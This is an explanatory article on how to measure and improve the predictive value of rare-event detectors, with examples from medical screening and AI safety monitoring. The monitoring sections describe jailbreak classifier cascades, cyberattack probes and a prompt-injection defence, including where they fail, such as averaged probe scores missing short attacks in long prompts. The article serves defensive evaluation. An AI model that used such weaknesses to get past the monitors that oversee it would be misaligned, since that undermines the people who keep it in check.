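|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,089 (all) | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 540 | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 270 | 22% |

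The reviewer in this table never tires, believes every alert and recognises every event, but runs out of time. More staff or shorter checks would solve this problem but would do little for a reviewer who has stopped believing the alerts. Removing false alerts helps with both problems, so field studies of better alerts can seldom separate people's response to the higher PPV from their response to the lighter workload.

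No good evidence supports a fixed minimum PPV. Carli and colleagues call values near or below 50% "very low", but they did not test how doctors respond at 50% or any other value. Bliss and colleagues found that most people adjust their response rate to the share of true alarms, which gives no reason to expect responses to drop suddenly at a particular PPV. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards stricter judgement also grew roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence.

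A designer can instead adjust the threshold probability for the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer checks every alert but recognises only a share r of the true ones, the PPV has to satisfy

```
PPV > [c / (b + c)] / r
```

With b = 50c, the minimum PPV is about 2% for a perfect reviewer and 3.3% for one who recognises 60% of true alerts. The designer should measure r at the PPV that reviewers will face in practice, because a trial in which half the alerts are true will probably overestimate r.

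## How can false alerts be reduced without missing many more events?

Raising a detector's cutoff removes false alerts, but it removes true ones too. A second test can remove false alerts while losing fewer true ones because it adds new evidence about the flagged cases.

### A second test for flagged cases

Suppose the 1,089 flagged cases in the running example go through a second test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and staff check only the cases that both tests flag.

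| | Events | Non-events | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Also flagged by the second test | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |
| Cleared by the second test | 4.5 | 949 | 0.5% |

The second test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a positive result raises the odds of an event from about 1:11 to 1.7:1. The PPV rises from 8.3% to 63%, while overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). If the second test were applied alone to all 100,000 cases, it would raise 4,995 false alerts and have a PPV of 1.9%, much lower than the detector's 8.3%. Its PPV is higher when it follows the detector because events are about 80 times as common among the flagged cases as among all cases.

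The second test avoids 949 needless checks but misses 4.5 more events, so it helps only if a correct alert is worth less than about 211 needless checks. With b = 50c, it raises the net gain from about 3,500c to 4,225c, before subtracting the cost of the test. It is therefore worth using if testing one flagged case costs less than about two thirds as much as a check.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AND rule, because both tests have to be positive. Under the OR rule, one positive result is enough. Running both tests on every case and using the OR rule would raise sensitivity to 99.5%, but it would produce 5,944 false alerts, so the PPV would be only 1.6%.

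The AND rule can lose many more events than it does here. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* simulates a two-stage assessment of 5,000 people, 240 of whom had a serious event. With fairly strict cutoffs, the first stage sent 599 people to the second and missed 80 events, and the second stage missed 57 more. Of the 112 people flagged by both stages, 103 had the event, a PPV of 92%, but the two stages together missed 57% of the events.

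### When both tests make the same mistakes

The PPV of 63% depends on the assumption that the second test is no more likely to flag one of the detector's false alerts than any other non-event. Suppose instead that half of the 999 false alerts always fool the second test, while it clears 95% of the rest:

```
false alerts left = 499.5 + 0.05 × 499.5 = 524.5

PPV = 85.5 / (85.5 + 524.5) = 14%
```

An ordinary evaluation of the second test could easily overlook this. The 500 or so non-events that it always wrongly flags are only 0.5% of all non-events, and a test with 95% specificity wrongly flags 5% of all non-events. Its developer could correctly measure its specificity on randomly chosen non-events and still not know how it performs after the detector. To find that out, the developer would have to measure its specificity on the non-events that the detector flags.

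Correlated errors also affect sensitivity, but in the opposite direction. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases that the first has flagged. This benefit is small compared with the possible effect on false alerts. With sensitivities of 90% and 95%, the pair's overall sensitivity must lie between 85% and 90%, whereas the number of false alerts that remain after both tests can range from none to all 999.

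Analysts often assume independence anyway. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons: the assumption simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

### Confirmatory tests in medicine

The blot that the 18-year-old blood donor received after her reactive ELISA was a second test of this kind. Health services now use rapid tests for much of their HIV testing, and since 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that every country require three reactive tests in a row, on three different products, for a positive diagnosis. It had previously accepted two where more than 5% of the population had HIV. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) compares the two strategies using a mathematical model. The figures are per 100,000 people tested:

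| Share of people tested who have HIV | False diagnoses, 2 tests | False diagnoses, 3 tests | PPV, 2 tests | PPV, 3 tests | Missed infections, 2 tests | Missed infections, 3 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 0.9 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 100 | 120 |
| 5% | 45 | 0.9 | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 50 | 60 |
| 1% | 47 | 0.9 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 0.9 | 91.2% | 99.8% | 5 | 6 |

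WHO wants a PPV of at least 99%, because a false diagnosis leads to lifelong treatment. When 1% of the people tested have HIV, the third test prevents about 46 false diagnoses but misses two more infections. It adds $1,632, or roughly $35 per false diagnosis prevented. This is a small part of the total cost of about $365,000, nearly all of which comes from the first test, because everyone takes it.

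With 98% specificity, the third test would cut false diagnoses by a factor of 50 if its errors were independent of the other tests' errors. Real tests may do worse. WHO cites a study of household survey data from Nigeria in which 1.4% of people had HIV and two tests had a PPV of 94%. The model's figures imply a PPV of about 97% at that prevalence, so the share of positive diagnoses that were false was nearly twice what the model would predict. The tests may have shared some errors, or staff may have mixed up samples.

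In *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*, Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues (2025) looked directly for errors shared by different rapid tests. They pooled studies from 14 countries that had each tried several tests on the same HIV-negative blood specimens. In nine countries, at least two products gave a false reaction to the same specimen. Three pairs of products did so in Mali but not in Zambia, so a combination that works in one country may fail in another. But the studies were small, with a median of 230 specimens, and most products gave false reactions to fewer than 1% of specimens, or about two per study. A country's study could therefore easily miss a pair of products that sometimes give false reactions to the same specimen.

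Countries use such studies to choose their tests and decide the order in which to use them. *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* found false reaction rates between 0% and 4% for eight products in Cameroon. For the first two tests, the researchers preferred products with no false reactions, and they ruled out the product with a 4% rate.

WHO advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. If a healthy person has had one false reaction and one correct negative, a second false reaction on the tiebreaker would lead to a false diagnosis. In one study that WHO cites, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false-positive results. WHO also recommends that a different health worker repeat the whole sequence before treatment starts, because further tests on a mislabelled sample won't reveal that it was mislabelled.

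Newborn screening follows the same pattern with rarer diseases. *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism* reports a pooled sensitivity of 99.1% and a PPV of 12.8% for the usual first test for metabolic disorders, and proposes that laboratories run a second test before they contact the family. The second test can use the same dried blood spot. *Current Status of Newborn Screening in Southeastern and Central Europe* distinguishes this second test from a diagnosis, which still requires a new sample.

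Sweden introduced such a test for congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), a hormone disorder that affects about 1 in 11,000 newborns there and can kill them within weeks. The first test measures one hormone, which is often high in healthy babies born early. The second measures five hormones more precisely. *Neonatal Screening for CAH in Sweden* (Engström, Zetterström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second test cut false positives by 88% and raised the PPV from 7% to 39%. Among full-term babies, the PPV rose from 14% to 84%.

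Engström and colleagues set the cutoffs using stored samples from 49 babies with CAH and 155 healthy babies whom the first test had wrongly flagged, so they measured the second test's specificity in the kind of healthy babies who would reach it. One of the hormones was present in 42 of the 49 babies with CAH and in none of the healthy ones. To avoid missing babies like the other seven, the laboratory uses an OR rule in the second stage, referring babies who have either that hormone or an abnormal ratio of three other hormones. An earlier screening effort that relied on such a ratio alone, with too high a cutoff, missed 25% of babies with the most dangerous form. Engström and colleagues found no missed cases in the first three years, but they think it takes more than a decade to be sure.

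### Cascades that watch AI models

A second stage can't recover an event that the first has missed, so it makes sense to set the first stage's cutoff low. Suppose a lower cutoff in the running example raises the detector's sensitivity to 98% and reduces its specificity to 90%. It now flags 98 events and 9,990 non-events. After the same second test, if its errors are independent of the detector's, 93 events and about 500 false alerts remain. Compared with the original detector on its own, this *cascade* catches three more events and raises half as many false alerts, but it requires the second test for 10,088 cases instead of 1,089.

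AI companies can afford to retest many alerts when the second test is another program. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in this case to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an intermediate version of the system, a small language model screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a model roughly three times as large. Because a flag from the small model led to a second check, not a refusal, the researchers could set its cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal data. The small model accounted for about 77% of the running cost because it examined every exchange.

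The later production system replaced the small model with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes while it writes its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the guarded model has already produced those numbers. When the researchers tried the system on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system flagged 50 (0.05%).

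The previous generation of classifiers had a reported flag rate of 0.38%, but the cascade doesn't account for all of the improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic and the intermediate cascade flagged 0.036%, a lower rate than the production system's. These are alert rates, which count real attacks as well as false alerts, so they don't give the PPV.

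The production system adds the two stages' scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45, so the second stage can't entirely overrule the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less about jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks. This is good evidence that they miss different attacks, although the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs. It doesn't show that they raise different false alerts, because the researchers measured agreement on attacks.

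### Graded alerts

A cascade treats a case that barely passes the first cutoff like one that passes it by a wide margin. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two cutoffs instead. Their probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini models. The system clears prompts that score below the lower cutoff, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Fanshawe and colleagues report that a similar procedure is known in the medical literature as "believe the extreme".

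The probe and language model together had a lower weighted error total than either alone when the language model judged about 8% of prompts, though the error bars were wide. In this total, a false alert on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse, presumably because it sometimes overruled the probe's correct judgments.

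An upper cutoff leaves all the false alerts above it in place. A Dutch study of newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), in which babies lack working immune cells, shows how many false alerts can remain. The first test counts fragments of DNA that developing immune cells leave in the blood, and a count of 10 or less leads to a referral. Duintjer, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Second-tier genetics improves newborn screening accuracy for SCID*, sequenced the relevant genes of 68 babies whom this test had flagged.

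| Rule | Referrals | Babies with a genetic cause | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone with a count of 10 or less | 68 | 15 | 22% |
| Refer only if sequencing finds a cause | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| The same, but refer at once if the count is 2 or less | 29 | 16 | 55% |

In this group, immediate referral of the lowest counts added 13 false positives and found no extra cases. The researchers still prefer it because sequencing missed one of eight other babies known to have SCID. A missed baby would probably die without treatment, which justifies the 13 referrals. The rule would have spared 39 of the 68 families a referral. Five of those babies had unexplained low immune cell counts, but none became seriously ill during follow-up.

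Graded alerts can also catch events that a single cutoff would miss. In the earlier example where 889 low-scoring alerts contained ten events, a full check of each alert wasn't worthwhile at b = 50c. A quick look at each record would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.57c and reviewers recognised the events just as well. But reviewers would have to do all those quick looks, and they are likely to overlook events that make up only 1.1% of what they see.

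### Testing a group in which events are more common

Testing people at higher risk raises the PPV but barely changes the number of false diagnoses per 100,000 people tested. WHO's table also shows that, with two tests, the PPV is 91.2% if 0.5% of people have HIV and 99.6% if 10% do, while false diagnoses per 100,000 fall only from 48 to 43. The PPV rises because there are more true positives, so targeting substantially reduces the number of false diagnoses only if the service tests fewer people.

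Testing fewer people means giving up the events among everyone else. Suppose 10,000 of the cases in the running example contain 60 of the 100 events:

| | Events flagged | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 higher-risk cases | 54 | 99 | 35% |
| The other 90,000 cases | 36 | 900 | 3.8% |

Running the detector only on the higher-risk cases would raise the PPV from 8.3% to 35% and remove nine tenths of the false alerts, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 54%. With b = 50c, this would be a mistake, because the PPV in the lower-risk group is still above the 2% threshold and ignoring those alerts would lose a net gain of about 900c. Targeting makes more sense if examining a case takes substantial resources even when it produces no alert. A higher prevalence also doesn't guarantee a higher PPV, as Tuttle and colleagues' results for older patients showed.

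Sweden's laboratory kept testing everyone but changed the cutoff for babies born at 35 or 36 weeks. These babies are less than 4% of births, yet they supplied 45% of the samples that needed the second test. Engström and colleagues looked up every baby with CAH born at that stage since screening began in 1986. All those with the severe forms had first-test values above 100, so the laboratory could raise this group's cutoff to 80. The evidence for such a change would be much weaker in a group with few past cases.

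### Combining signals over time

A detector that examines the same case repeatedly can wait for a signal to persist before alerting. If the detector in the running example had to flag a case twice, and its errors on the two occasions were independent, it would raise only 10 false alerts and still catch 81 events. But successive readings, like the blood donor's repeated ELISA, are rarely independent, and waiting leaves staff less time to act.

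Averaging is a less strict way to do this. Anthropic's probe produces a score for every token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes in one step. A single misleading token could make it flag a harmless exchange, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and use a running average in operation. The drawback is that averaging can also hide a short but genuine signal. Kramár and colleagues tested several probes on extremely long prompts, some of which contained a short request for help with an attack:

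| How the probe combines its scores | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% |

The probes also differ in other ways, so the method of combining scores may not fully explain the difference. Still, one would expect this pattern, because an attack of a few dozen tokens hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands, while a prompt that long is likely to contain some harmless token with a high score. The averaging period has to be about as long as the signal, and designers may not know that length in advance.

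### Referrals to a person

Many systems can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Such a system can appear to have few false positives because it refers most cases. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, whose descriptions and outputs can contain such instructions.

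They ran the defence on 5,000 samples, of which 3,479 were malicious. It allowed 1,525, blocked 51 and referred the other 3,424, or 68.5%, to a person. Its error rates depend on what one calls a referral:

| | Referrals count as alerts | Only blocks count as alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| False-positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |

Quoting the sensitivity from the left column with the false-positive rate from the right would be misleading, because no single detector has both. The 1.51% false-positive rate also has little to do with detecting attacks. The software mistakenly applied a filter meant for the model's output to the input, and that filter blocked all 23 of the harmless requests that the system stopped, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

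The left column applies if people have to check the referrals. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its rates would produce about 11,700 false alerts and 95 true ones per 100,000 requests, for a PPV of 0.8%. Checking all of them at two minutes each would take nearly 400 hours. This is only a rough estimate of the workload, because the system was tuned on the same samples used to measure the rates. In addition, about two thirds of the samples were text inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone showed whether a sample was malicious.

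Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tried adding a language model to review some of the uncertain cases. It reviewed about a third of all requests, taking 2.5 seconds for each, and turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which shortened the queue for human reviewers by 44%. But it cleared no requests, so with referrals counted as alerts, the sensitivity and false-positive rate did not change. The same 178 harmless requests were still false positives, and the system now blocked 49 more of them outright.

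## How can predictive values be estimated when events are scarce?

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a realistic test set with 100 events would contain 100,000 cases, and someone would have to label them all. Developers usually collect events wherever they can find them and add far fewer non-events than a realistic set would have. The test set for the prompt-injection defence, for example, was 70% malicious. A PPV measured on such a set greatly overstates the PPV in ordinary use. But the sensitivity and false-positive rate may still hold, and if they do, they can be combined with the real prevalence to calculate the PPV.

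### Recomputing the PPV

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to find early neoplasia (cancer, or abnormal tissue that may become cancer) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. A team from the University of York tested its model on a fifth of the training images. The team's reported rates imply that this set had 32 images with neoplasia and 587 without. The model flagged 21 of the 32 and 6 of the 587, so its PPV was 21/27, or 78%.

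In real surveillance, the organisers expected about 100 normal images for each one with neoplasia. At that ratio, the same error rates give a much lower PPV:

```
sensitivity         = 21 / 32 = 65.6%
false-positive rate = 6 / 587 = 1.02%

For 100 images with neoplasia and 10,000 without:
true alerts  = 0.656 × 100     = 66
false alerts = 0.0102 × 10,000 = 102
PPV          = 66 / 168        = 39%
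```

If a publication gives only the PPV and the prevalence of its test set, the odds form gives the same answer. The odds that an alert was true were 21:6, or 3.5, and the ratio of neoplasia to normal images was 5.45 times what it would be in practice. Dividing 3.5 by 5.45 gives odds of 0.64, which is again a PPV of 39%.

The PPV estimate of 39% is imprecise because it depends on only six false alerts. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the PPV could be anywhere from 23% to 64%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

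For the final test, the organisers had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia. They corrected the ratio to 100:1 by resampling 1,000 times. Each time, they kept all the normal images, drew enough neoplasia images to reach that ratio, and calculated each model's results. They also fixed the sensitivity at 90% before comparing PPVs, because a model can reach a high PPV by flagging only the most obvious cases. When the York team lowered its cutoff to catch 90% of the neoplasia in its own test images, its PPV fell from 78% to 8.9%.

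In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) also found that PPV depended on the cutoff. Their study covered software that looks for blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, and at a simulated low prevalence its PPV ranged from 1% to 67% across cutoffs. Recomputing a PPV for the right prevalence does not make it more useful if the cutoff is wrong.

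### Test cases that are easier or harder than real ones

Recomputing the PPV corrects for the number of non-events but not for how hard they are to distinguish from events. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) evaluates programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. One method wrongly matched 0.0% of unrelated pairs chosen at random, but 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. The latter are *hard negatives*, non-events that closely resemble events.

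Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity has these two false-positive rates, and that 0.1% of 100,000 cases are events. Its PPV then depends on how many of the real non-events are hard:

| Non-events | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All random | about 0 | about 100% |
| 5% hard, the rest random | 230 | 28% |
| 20% hard, the rest random | 919 | 8.9% |
| All hard | 4,595 | 1.9% |

A test set of random non-events would give the result in the first row, and a test set of hard ones the result in the last. Either can be appropriate, depending on which cases the system handles in use. A company that matches names usually sorts them into groups of similar names first and compares only names within a group, so most of the non-matches its program has to reject are hard negatives. A benchmark of random pairs would therefore give a precision "no practitioner will observe". A detector that examines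 all of a service's ordinary traffic handles mostly easy negatives, so a test set of hard ones would understate its precision.

Developers can handle both situations by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each kind of non-event and weighting each rate by how common that kind is in use. They can estimate how common each kind is by labelling a few hundred ordinary cases, since this doesn't require finding any events.

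The same problem affects sensitivity. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn that tests of rare-event detectors can have an unrealistic balance of events and non-events, or lack difficult events. They apply their advice to three tasks in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects: finding reports that involve pregnancy, finding duplicate reports, and removing people's names from reports. A developer who collects events by searching for obvious keywords will have a test set full of events that are easy to find. Recomputing the PPV can't reveal this, because the difficult events are missing from the data. Noren and colleagues therefore recommend examining individual cases in a structured way as well as calculating statistics.

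Planted events may be too easy to detect for the same reason. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a robot that sorted blood tubes and detected handling errors with 99.98% accuracy. The researchers had prepared the tubes according to seven predefined scenarios, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn against expecting the same performance on errors in routine work.

### The rule of three

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make many in use. Suppose its true false-positive rate is f. The chance that it flags none of n independent non-events is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the largest false-positive rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test:

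```
(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n
```

If a detector raises no false alerts on 6,000 non-events, its false-positive rate is below 3/6,000, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. This calculation uses the *rule of three*, which sets the upper bound at about 3/*n* when none of *n* non-events triggers an alert. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00.

For rare events, the difference between "no false alerts in the test" and "no false alerts" is large. The table shows the worst PPV compatible with a perfect test, again with a sensitivity of 90% and 100 events among 100,000 cases:

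| Non-events tested, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate | False alerts in use | Lowest PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 | 64% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A detector that raises no false alerts on 300 harmless cases might still be no better than the one in the running example. A single false alert raises the upper limit on the false alert rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

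The rule assumes that the n cases are independent and resemble the cases seen in use. The 5,000 results reported for the tube-sorting robot came from running the same 1,000 tubes five times. If the robot judges a tube correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the safe value of n is closer to 1,000. Similarly, 6,000 messages written by 50 people, or 6,000 images of 200 patients, count as fewer than 6,000 independent cases.

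### Auditing the unflagged cases

The PPV is the easiest of these measures to check once a detector is running. The detector's owner can investigate a random sample of alerts and count the true ones, without estimating prevalence, sensitivity or specificity. If 17 of 200 alerts are true, the estimated PPV is 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%.

Sensitivity is much harder to check because the missed events are hidden among the unflagged cases. In the running example, 10 of the 98,911 unflagged cases are events. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 of them at random and finds no events. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged cases could be events, or about 297. The detector found 90 events, so its sensitivity could be as low as 90/387, or 23%.

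Finding one event would hardly improve the estimate. Each audited case represents 99 unflagged ones, so the auditor would estimate that the detector had missed 99 events and that its sensitivity was 48%. The true sensitivity is 90%, but an audit of this size can only give an estimate of 100% if it finds no events, or 48% or lower if it finds any.

To show that sensitivity is at least 80%, the auditor would have to examine about 13,200 unflagged cases, twelve times the number of alerts, and find no events. The audit would probably still fail, because a sample that large has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the ten missed events.

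Many organisations never audit unflagged cases and learn about events only by following up alerts. Every event in their records therefore has an alert, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. This is an extreme case of *verification bias*, which arises when a detector's result affects whether anyone checks the case. A small audit doesn't remove the bias if the analyst pools the results. With 1,089 flagged cases and 1,000 unflagged ones, the pooled data would contain, on average, 90 flagged events and 0.1 missed ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 99.9%. The analyst has to multiply the missed events by 99 before comparing them with the flagged events.

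Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, faced this problem with a scanner that searches for security weaknesses in the code of tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol. Kraishan labelled 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and 56% were real. Kraishan also hand-labelled 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Two contained a real weakness, a miss rate of 1.7% with a confidence interval of 0.5% to 5.9%.

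Within these labelled cases, sensitivity was between 94% and 100% for each type of weakness. But Kraishan states that the scanner's sensitivity in the whole population is "not identifiable", because nobody knows how many weaknesses there are in total. The 94% comes from 33 true findings and 2 misses (33 of 35), even though the labelled cases included a far smaller share of all unflagged files than of all findings.

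The scanner examined 248,817 files and reported 4,719 findings, of which perhaps 2,600 were real. If the 120 files were a random sample of the unflagged files, a rough estimate is that 4,100 unflagged files contain a missed weakness, with a confidence interval of 1,200 to 14,400. The scanner's sensitivity would then be about 39%, with a range of 15% to 68%. The 1.7% miss rate, which Kraishan calls small, could therefore mean that the scanner misses more weaknesses than it finds, because there are so many unflagged files.

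If the detector produces scores, an auditor can improve on a purely random sample by examining more cases just below the cutoff, where missed events are likely to be more common. This finds more events for the same effort, but the auditor then has to weight each event by the number of cases it represents. The auditor should also sample some cases with very low scores, because the detector's most surprising failures would be there.

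### Estimating prevalence from alerts

Recomputing the PPV requires the real prevalence, which is often the least certain input. The share of cases the detector flags is a poor estimate of it. In the running example, that share is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true prevalence.

If somebody has investigated a sample of alerts, the formula from the first section can be turned round:

```
prevalence = alert rate × PPV / sensitivity
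```

Kraishan used the first part of this calculation. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.14% of servers, and multiplying the reports of each type of weakness by that type's measured PPV reduced this to about 7.6%. The PPVs ranged from 17% to 93% across types, so a single average would have been misleading. Kraishan did not divide by sensitivity and describes the corrected figures as lower bounds. If the scanner misses as much as the 120 unflagged files suggest, the true prevalence could be far higher.

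When nobody has investigated the alerts, the *Rogan-Gladen correction* estimates prevalence from the error rates measured in a test. The alert rate is p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

```
prevalence = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

           = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%)
           = 0.1%
```

The correction recovers the right answer here because the false-positive rate is exactly right. With a slightly different value, it fails:

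| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

A test on 10,000 non-events would typically measure the false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a prevalence of 0.1% from zero. The correction works much better for common events. If the prevalence were 25%, assuming a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would lower the estimate only to 24%.

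Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, apply a more elaborate version of this idea to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. Few pages from before 2022 can contain text written or edited by AI, so flags on those pages show how often the detectors wrongly flag human text. They let the error rates vary by language, type of website and length of text, and estimate that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The estimate accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

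Even so, the corrected estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a website is in the web's network of links. The true figures were presumably close to zero. An error of a few points hardly affects the conclusion that AI text has become common. But for an event with a prevalence of 0.1%, the same error would be up to 50 times the prevalence, and investigating a sample of alerts would be a much better method.

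### Judging a PPV when prevalence is uncertain

*Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* (Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2024) gives the example of a test for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 66.7% and a specificity of 62.3%, so its PPV is 16% if one person in ten has cancer and 31% if one in five does. A doctor might wait and see at 16% but order a colonoscopy at 31%.

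Ben-Haim and Dacso propose asking how wrong the prevalence estimate can be before the PPV becomes unacceptably wrong, which requires no probability distribution for the prevalence. In their main example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and an expert puts the prevalence at 15%, give or take 5 points or more. The PPV is then 61%. If the doctor can tolerate an error of 20 points in the PPV, the prevalence may be anywhere between 7.5% and 22.5%, a range they consider too narrow to rely on. The NPV of 98% is much more robust, changing by no more than 5 points even if the true prevalence is 25 points above the estimate.

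For a rare event, the robustness of the NPV is mostly an illusion. Suppose the prevalence in the running example could be anything from 0.03% to 0.3%:

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2.6% | 99.997% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 99.990% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.3% | 21% | 99.970% | 1 in 3,300 |

When the prevalence changes tenfold, the NPV barely changes, but the residual risk changes tenfold too. Uncertainty about prevalence therefore matters as much for ruling out an event as it does for relying on the PPV.

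Ben-Haim and Dacso also find that the PPV is more robust when specificity is lower, and suggest that this may justify using a less specific test. That seems a poor reason to choose one. If the specificity in this example were 90% instead of 99%, the PPV would range only from 0.3% to 2.6%, so estimates would be off by fewer percentage points only because the PPV would be close to zero at every prevalence.

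A decision may not require a precise prevalence. If a correct alert is worth 50 needless checks, an alert is worth checking when its odds of being true exceed 1:50. Since an alert multiplies the odds by 90, the odds before the alert must exceed 1:4,500. The detector's owner therefore only has to judge whether more than about one case in 4,500 is an event. Every prevalence in the table is above this threshold, although the PPV varies by a factor of eight.

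### The unit of counting

All these calculations assume everyone agrees on what a case is. Suppose the 100,000 cases in the running example are conversations of 20 messages each, and each of the 100 events is a single harmful message. The detector examines one message at a time and flags a conversation if it flags any message in it. It flags only the harmful message in each of the 90 conversations it correctly flags, and an average of three messages per conversation in the 999 it wrongly flags.

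| | Per conversation | Per message |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.15% |
| PPV | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| NPV | 99.99% | 99.9995% |

Both columns describe the same alerts. The detector looks more specific per message because each harmless conversation contains 20 messages that it can classify correctly, but its PPV per message is lower because false alerts occur in groups of three. Combining the false-positive rate per message with the prevalence per conversation would give a PPV of 38%, which is wrong for both messages and conversations.

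The most useful unit is usually whatever a person checks at one time. The left column applies if reviewers open a flagged conversation once and read all of it, and the right column applies if every flagged message interrupts somebody.

The choice is more complicated for detectors that monitor patients over time. Daluwatte, Yaghouby and Scully (2019), in *A framework to characterize the performance of early warning index alarm systems*, compared two alarms for dangerous falls in blood pressure, using 16 recordings of sheep that were losing blood and 12 of stable sheep. The first alarm switched on and off whenever an index crossed its cutoff. The second stayed on until the index had been low for ten minutes. Counted by recording, both alarms had a sensitivity of 14/16 and a PPV of 14/19, but the first gave 62 warnings and the second gave 25. The researchers considered a warning timely if it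 came between 1 and 14 minutes before the fall in pressure. Of the first alarm's warnings, 19% were timely, compared with 40% of the second's.

In *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (2021), Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues studied an early warning score in 3,410 intensive care patients, 283 of whom had a code blue, an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. Calculating the score from the worst measurements in each two-hour interval, instead of from every new measurement, cut false alarms from 0.19 to 0.08 an hour. At the lower rate, a patient who stayed for 161 hours, the median for those without an emergency, would have about 13 false alarms. A patient-level evaluation would count these as one false positive, because it counts each patient without an emergency only once, however many alarms sound.

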